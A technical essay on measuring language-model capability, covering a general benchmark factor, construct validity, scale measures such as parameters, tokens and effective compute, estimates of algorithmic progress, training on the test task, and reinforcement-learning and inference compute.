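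Most of the common factor seems to have existed before the fine-tuning. The original models were ranked by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, this ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

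We can't tell from rank one whether the single factor is size. Apart from noise, the table would have rank one if ability depended only on scale, but also if it depended on scale and the quality of the training data, as long as both raised every benchmark in the same proportions. Zhang and colleagues plotted the largest component against pretraining compute for the models whose token counts are public, and the two rose together. But they didn't repeat the analysis at a fixed compute, and their models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which is wide enough that scale alone could easily produce a dominant component. The 93% for Qwen could mean that size matters more within a family, where models differ less in other ways.

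Their results therefore strengthen the case for a single general factor over several narrower ones, but they don't show how much of the general factor reflects scale.

### When a factor counts as an ability

Variation that scale can't explain still may not reflect an ability. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

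Whether the general factor is more than model size depends on what one takes validity to be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three philosophical accounts. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. On Messick's and Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. On Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results, and a test is valid if its scores fit those relations.

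The causal account is hard to satisfy for a general ability in language models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to particular mechanisms inside a network, but Freiesleben points out that they haven't done this convincingly for anything as broad as reasoning. Parameter count, by contrast, certainly exists and affects scores. If u were zero for every model, a benchmark average would arguably meet Borsboom's conditions as an indirect measure of size.

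Freiesleben prefers the network account, which treats a general factor as a constraint on the pattern of correlations, requiring different abilities to rise and fall together systematically. The factor need not be a thing inside the model. Scores should correlate where the theory expects it (convergent validity) and not elsewhere (discriminant validity). Human psychology already has such a network, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben would start from this theory and revise it where language models differ, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for humans. Kearns objects that applying such a theory to language models would distort it, because people have no scaling laws.

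Size belongs in the network whether or not the general factor is distinct from it. If general ability is distinct from size, it should differ among models of equal size, and those differences should predict results on tasks not used to estimate it. The BBH forecasts partly meet this condition, but all 19 subtasks come from one benchmark and share its multiple-choice format, so a strong positive correlation among them could reflect the format as well as the ability. When the scores don't fit the theory, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

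Even among models of the same size, correlations between benchmarks can't show whether a single ability underlies them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which abilities are separate and developers have to work on each of them. Benchmarks would correlate strongly in the contingent world too, because customers want all the abilities and well-funded developers improve them all at once. In that case, u would mostly measure how much work a developer had put in.

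Epoch AI found one dominant component that explains about half of the variance in its data. The second component, "Claudiness", is of borderline significance but seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world. If progress in coding carried over fully to mathematics, a developer's priorities would not produce a separate component.

### Experiments that could settle it

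To measure u properly, researchers would need many models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different data and training methods. Each model should come from a separate pretraining run, because fine-tunes of one base model would bring back the problem of shared ancestry. If benchmark scores were uncorrelated among such models, the general factor would depend on scale alone. If they were strongly correlated, it would also depend on other things, and researchers could use the covariance formula to estimate Var(u).

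The models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 mixtures of text would be a convenient place to start, because models of the same size were trained with the same compute. But with only 25 models, a correlation of 0.48 between two benchmarks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.74, compared with 0.37 to 0.58 for 200 models. The largest of these models also have only 1 billion parameters, so harder benchmarks would distinguish poorly between them. A few repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much of u is due to chance.

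Interventions are needed to distinguish a general ability from a set of skills that developers happen to improve together. If a change in training works only through a general ability, it should raise each benchmark score in proportion to that benchmark's loading. In the two-benchmark example, a tenfold increase in scale raises ability by 0.8 and the scores by 0.72 and 0.64. If better data at the same scale raised ability by 0.2, the scores should rise by 0.18 and 0.16, which is the same 9-to-8 ratio. If the data instead raised one score by 0.18 and left the other unchanged, it must have improved something narrower than general ability.

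The most informative experiment would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a large amount of extra material in one subject, such as mathematics, while keeping total compute the same, and then test them on unrelated tasks that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. The extra mathematics should raise scores on those tasks in a deep world, but in a contingent world it should leave them unchanged, or lower them slightly because it replaced other text. Epoch AI suggests a simpler test, checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlates with general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Researchers who train their own models wouldn't have this problem.

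## Which measure of scale the model should use

Some of the studies so far measured scale by parameter count and others by training compute, and the choice affects the results. For example, Kearns's estimate that size accounts for about 48% of the variance in general ability left out training tokens. The other main options are loss and effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently a developer used it.

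### Parameters, tokens and compute

A regression on parameter count would predict the same score for two models with 7 billion parameters, even if one was trained on 200 billion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives losses of 2.152 for the first and 2.065 for the second. A model trained on only 200 billion tokens would need about 46 billion parameters to reach 2.065. The second model also used ten times the compute. If the first scores 30% on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing, the slope found by Mertens and colleagues implies about 49% for the second. The regression would treat this difference as error, or as ability unrelated to scale.

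The slope for parameters also depends on how much training data developers use at each model size. The eight GPT-3 models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so ten times the parameters meant ten times the compute. In a series trained on 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute. If scores depended only on compute, and in the same way in both series, the slope for parameters would still be twice as steep in the second.

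Parameter count is still useful for some purposes, because it is known for nearly every open model and seems to matter especially for recalling facts. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested 23 base models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The logarithm of size explained 81% of the variance in scores for recalling facts, but only about 50% for vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Models of equal size can still differ a lot in how well they recall facts. The 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 scored 58% and 43%.

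Compute also has a weakness, because it ignores how the developer divided it between parameters and training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens uses the same compute as Chinchilla, but the formula gives it a loss of 2.031, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla. With a better division, a developer could reach 2.031 using about a sixth of the compute. The penalty on benchmarks may be smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times the parameters but used similar compute. When both counts are available, entering parameters and tokens separately, as Sloth does, avoids assuming how they trade off.

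Loss combines the effects of parameters, training tokens and architecture in one number, but it is hard to compare between developers. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, losses of 2.0 and 2.5 per token both equal 0.5 per character. Developers also measure loss on different texts, and many don't publish it. Loss is therefore most useful for comparing models within one developer's series.

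### Mixture-of-experts models and distillation

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain several sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. They therefore have two parameter counts, the total and the number used per token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters in total but uses 10 billion per token, and trains on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the total count in the formula would overstate this tenfold.

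The active parameter count is the right one for calculating compute, but inactive parameters also contribute to performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate from the literature that a mixture-of-experts model does as well as an ordinary Transformer with twice the compute. According to the slides for *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), the amount of training data these models need grows with their total parameters. A regression could include the ratio of total to active parameters as another variable.

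Distillation causes a different problem, because a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" and the usual formula counts only the student's training. Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and a teacher with 70 billion parameters computes predictions for all of those tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the teacher's predictions take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, almost eight times the student's training compute, before counting any of the teacher's own training. For this reason, Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models when they estimate efficiency. Including them would make their developers' methods look more efficient than they are.

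### Effective compute

A logit regression with period and developer effects can express each of these effects as a multiple of compute. Let β be the slope on log₁₀C, and δ the advantage in log-odds of newer models, or of one developer's models. To find how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount, set β log₁₀M equal to δ. This gives

M = 10^(δ/β),

or exp(δ/β) if the regression uses natural logarithms of compute. Effective compute is M × C.

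In the data of Mertens and colleagues, δ is 0.692 for models released between July 2024 and March 2025, relative to those released between October 2022 and September 2023. Since β is 0.789, M is 10^0.877, or 7.5, so an early model would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a late one. The middles of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the gain a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. But δ is already 0.702 for the period in between, so the regression shows no further progress after the middle of 2024.

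The multiplier M is much less certain than it looks, because β is in the exponent. If β were one standard error lower and δ stayed the same, M would be 14 instead of 7.5. Using the other samples' coefficients in the formula gives even more varied results.

| Sample | Slope β | Period effect δ | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
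| Major developers, less compute | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 |

The period effects in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a multiplier of 1 is also plausible there.

A regression on effective compute is the same as a regression on compute with period and developer effects, because the analyst has to estimate δ from benchmark scores. Sloth's family intercepts serve the same purpose as these effects. For a new developer's first model, a forecaster has no scores from which to estimate the developer's part of effective compute. It therefore seems better to put recorded quantities into the measurement model and report effective compute as an output.

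### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers call the yearly growth in M algorithmic progress. In 2024 a team led by Ho and Besiroglu estimated that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Later estimates range from about 2 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual innovations behind the factor of 22,000. They removed modern components from small Transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the move from LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for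 mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers still left the total below 100.

Most of the missing progress may depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, loss fell faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs. If, for example, the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.08 for Transformers and C^−0.06 for LSTMs, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.08), or C^0.75, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore grows as C^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. They attribute a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, and a 3.7-fold gain to Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of the balance between parameters and data. With the remaining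 innovations, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

This is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues say the result is sensitive to the LSTM exponent. But it shows why a single rate can mislead. In their calculation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A measurement model with shared slopes for scale can't represent an innovation that helps large models more than small ones.

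Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from capability scores in their Rosetta Stone paper. They divided 0.297, the yearly growth in capability that compute didn't explain, by 0.168, the slope k from the Llama families, and got exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

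The choice of models to compare also makes a large difference. For each level of capability, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It finds that the compute required fell about 60-fold a year, averaged over levels with subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for what they could do. Later models can easily match an inefficient early model with less compute. The figure may still be a fair estimate of how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with the leading ones, but not of how quickly the best methods improve.

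*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate a gain of about 3 times a year. This is similar to estimates for training but may not confirm them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the figure concerns the cost of using models, and attributes most of the gain to distillation, which can make a model cheap to run without lowering the cost of creating its capabilities.

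Better data may also account for much of the algorithmic progress in these estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data contributed more of the improvement than better recipes did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the progress may come from data quality, but notes that relaxing the usual assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

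### Training on the test task

Some of the apparent efficiency of newer models may come from preparation for the benchmarks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. A developer can do this without leaked questions, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or by using benchmark results to choose between data mixtures.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted

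score = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the log compute at which scores start to rise, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. The scores of Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had looked very different before, but now followed nearly the same curve against compute.

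Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models on the task data produced an advantage like that of the newer models, and fine-tuning all the models afterwards removed it. The second changed the question format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers as continuations of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but a large one appeared when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does. Conversely, removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the advantage there. The newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests, rather than more knowledgeable or more familiar with the particular questions.

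Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far the best scores at each level of compute had risen since November 2023. After equal fine-tuning, about a sixth of this improvement remained. With 56 models, a difference of a few points could also go undetected.

Still, the results strengthen the case for plain compute. Fine-tuning the older models on more MMLU-style questions raised the share of variance explained by log compute from 63% to 95%, and scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^22. Compute may therefore be a good measure of scale, even across families, when models have had equal preparation. Otherwise, a developer or period effect partly measures preparation, and M overstates the improvement in general ability. However, fine-tuning models to equalize their preparation is expensive, and many benchmarks have no suitable training data.

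### What well-prepared models reach

Another way to handle unequal preparation is to look only at the best results for each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fit

q(C) = y₀ + L σ(a + β log₁₀C),

where q is the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below, C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lower limit of the curve and L is its height.

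The paper's regression estimates the 98th percentile of scores rather than the average. It applies a penalty of 0.98 for each unit by which a model exceeds the curve and 0.02 for each unit by which it falls short, so the best fit leaves about 2% of models above the curve. The paper doesn't use the single best score because that score can be a fluke. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

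The table sets the fitted scores at 10^24 FLOP beside the results on stability from one period to the next.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |
| IFEval | 82.8% | Rose at first |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Kept rising |

The new evaluations covered models released up to March 2026. The older curves still lay above nearly all of them except on MATH Level 5, where the improvement came mainly from models with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore adds little to scores that depend on knowledge but a lot to scores for mathematics and instruction following.

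In a separate analysis by parameter count, they estimated the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the start and end of the data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that size still limits knowledge. This agrees with the results on remembered facts, but the scores don't show that size has stopped mattering for mathematics. On the logit scale, their late-period slope for size is steeper on MATH Level 5 (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). The best small models have nearly reached the top of the mathematics test, which leaves larger ones little room to do better.

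By the third of four periods on the older version of the leaderboard, greater compute clearly raised the best scores only on MMLU and made little or no difference on the other five benchmarks. Those tests had become too easy or their questions had leaked, but an analyst who fitted the scores might wrongly conclude that scale no longer matters.

These curves are a practical guide to what a given amount of pretraining can support. They are less suitable as the scale equation of a measurement model, because they describe the top of the score distribution and treat each benchmark separately. The recorded compute also excludes any compute the developer used for post-training.

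### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

That omission matters most for reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues examined leading models, many of them proprietary, and found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with pretraining compute but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME competition did not. Scores already near the maximum may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that developers now improve mathematical ability with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely.

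OpenAI's models may be the clearest example. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base model of GPT-4o. If so, pretraining compute explains none of the differences between them. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose from 1.77 for GPT-4o to 2.65 for GPT-5. Their average slope is 0.168 per unit of natural-log compute, so matching this gain through pretraining alone would have taken exp(0.88/0.168) ≈ 190 times the compute.

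The model needs separate terms for pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute, because a unit of one can evidently have a very different effect from a unit of the other. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Adding the two together raises log₁₀C by 0.016 over pretraining alone, which at a slope of 0.79 predicts a gain of 0.013 in log-odds. But Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which at the same slope would be a gain of 0.79.

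Khatri and colleagues propose a law for reinforcement learning with the base model and training problems held fixed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting value and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The fraction multiplying A − R₀ equals σ(B ln(C/C_mid)), so this is another logistic curve in log compute, but with a ceiling estimated from the data. If R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52.5% after 30,000 and 57% after 90,000.

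For a model with 8 billion parameters, the law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000, on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours extrapolated successfully to 45,000. The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the last layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The larger model also had a higher ceiling, which suggests that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

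*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this law with a straight line in log compute. Both fitted the observed runs with an average R² above 0.99, because most runs end before the curve flattens. Extrapolation to twice the compute was reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Estimates of the ceiling from a short run may therefore be unreliable.

Reasoning models also use compute during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this inference-time scaling as a source of improvement separate from larger training runs. Inference compute belongs to a particular attempt at the test, since the same model can write 1,000 tokens before answering one time and 20,000 the next. A measurement model could allow for all three kinds of compute with

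ability = family + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ h(R) + β₄ log T + u,

where R is now the reinforcement-learning compute and T is the number of tokens the model writes per question. The function h has to be zero for models without reinforcement learning, whose log R would be undefined, and should level off at high values. If pretraining really does set the ceiling, the equation also needs an interaction between h(R) and N or D.

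Existing models of scores cover only parts of this equation. Sloth and the IRT model of Truong and colleagues combine training scale with repeated attempts, but omit reinforcement learning and the length of a single attempt. Khatri and colleagues vary reinforcement learning but study only a few base models.

The terms would be hard to separate using public leaderboard data, because leading developers have increased all kinds of compute together. If log pretraining compute and h(R) had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each slope would be 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.81)). Comparisons within one model are more informative. Testing the same model at several reasoning lengths isolates β₄, and testing checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning isolates β₃.

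### Secret compute and the slopes

Using compute as the measure of scale requires figures that many developers don't publish. Analysts then have to drop the most capable models or rely on outside estimates. Dropping them narrows the range of compute in the data, so the slope at the frontier has to be guessed.

How much random errors in the estimates flatten the slope depends on how widely compute varies. If x is log₁₀C, the fitted slope is on average

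β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(error)).

Errors that are typically a factor of two therefore reduce the fitted slope by only 9% across the models of Mertens and colleagues. But among models whose compute varies tenfold, the standard deviation of x is about 0.30, the same as that of the error, so the fitted slope would be half the true one.

Such errors can also make algorithmic progress appear where there was none. Suppose the true slope is 0.8, newer models have on average ten times the compute of older ones, and methods haven't improved at all. Newer models then score 0.8 higher in log-odds. If errors reduce the fitted slope to 0.4, compute explains only half of this rise, and the regression assigns the other 0.4 to the period. The estimated multiplier is then 10^(0.4/0.4), or 10, when it should be 1.

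But errors in outside estimates may not be random. If analysts assume that an impressive model must have used a lot of compute, their estimates partly depend on the scores that the regression is supposed to explain. The slope would then be too steep, and progress would look too slow. Studies that use outside estimates can check for this bias by repeating the analysis without them, as Mertens and colleagues did.

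A latent regression can also treat the true compute as unknown. The analyst gives each model's compute a range, perhaps a few percent for a published token count and a factor of three for a guess, and estimates compute, ability and slopes together. Models with undisclosed compute still help to estimate the benchmarks' loadings but have less influence on the slopes. Because their scores would also shift their estimated compute, it would be circular to cite that estimate as evidence of how much compute a developer had used.
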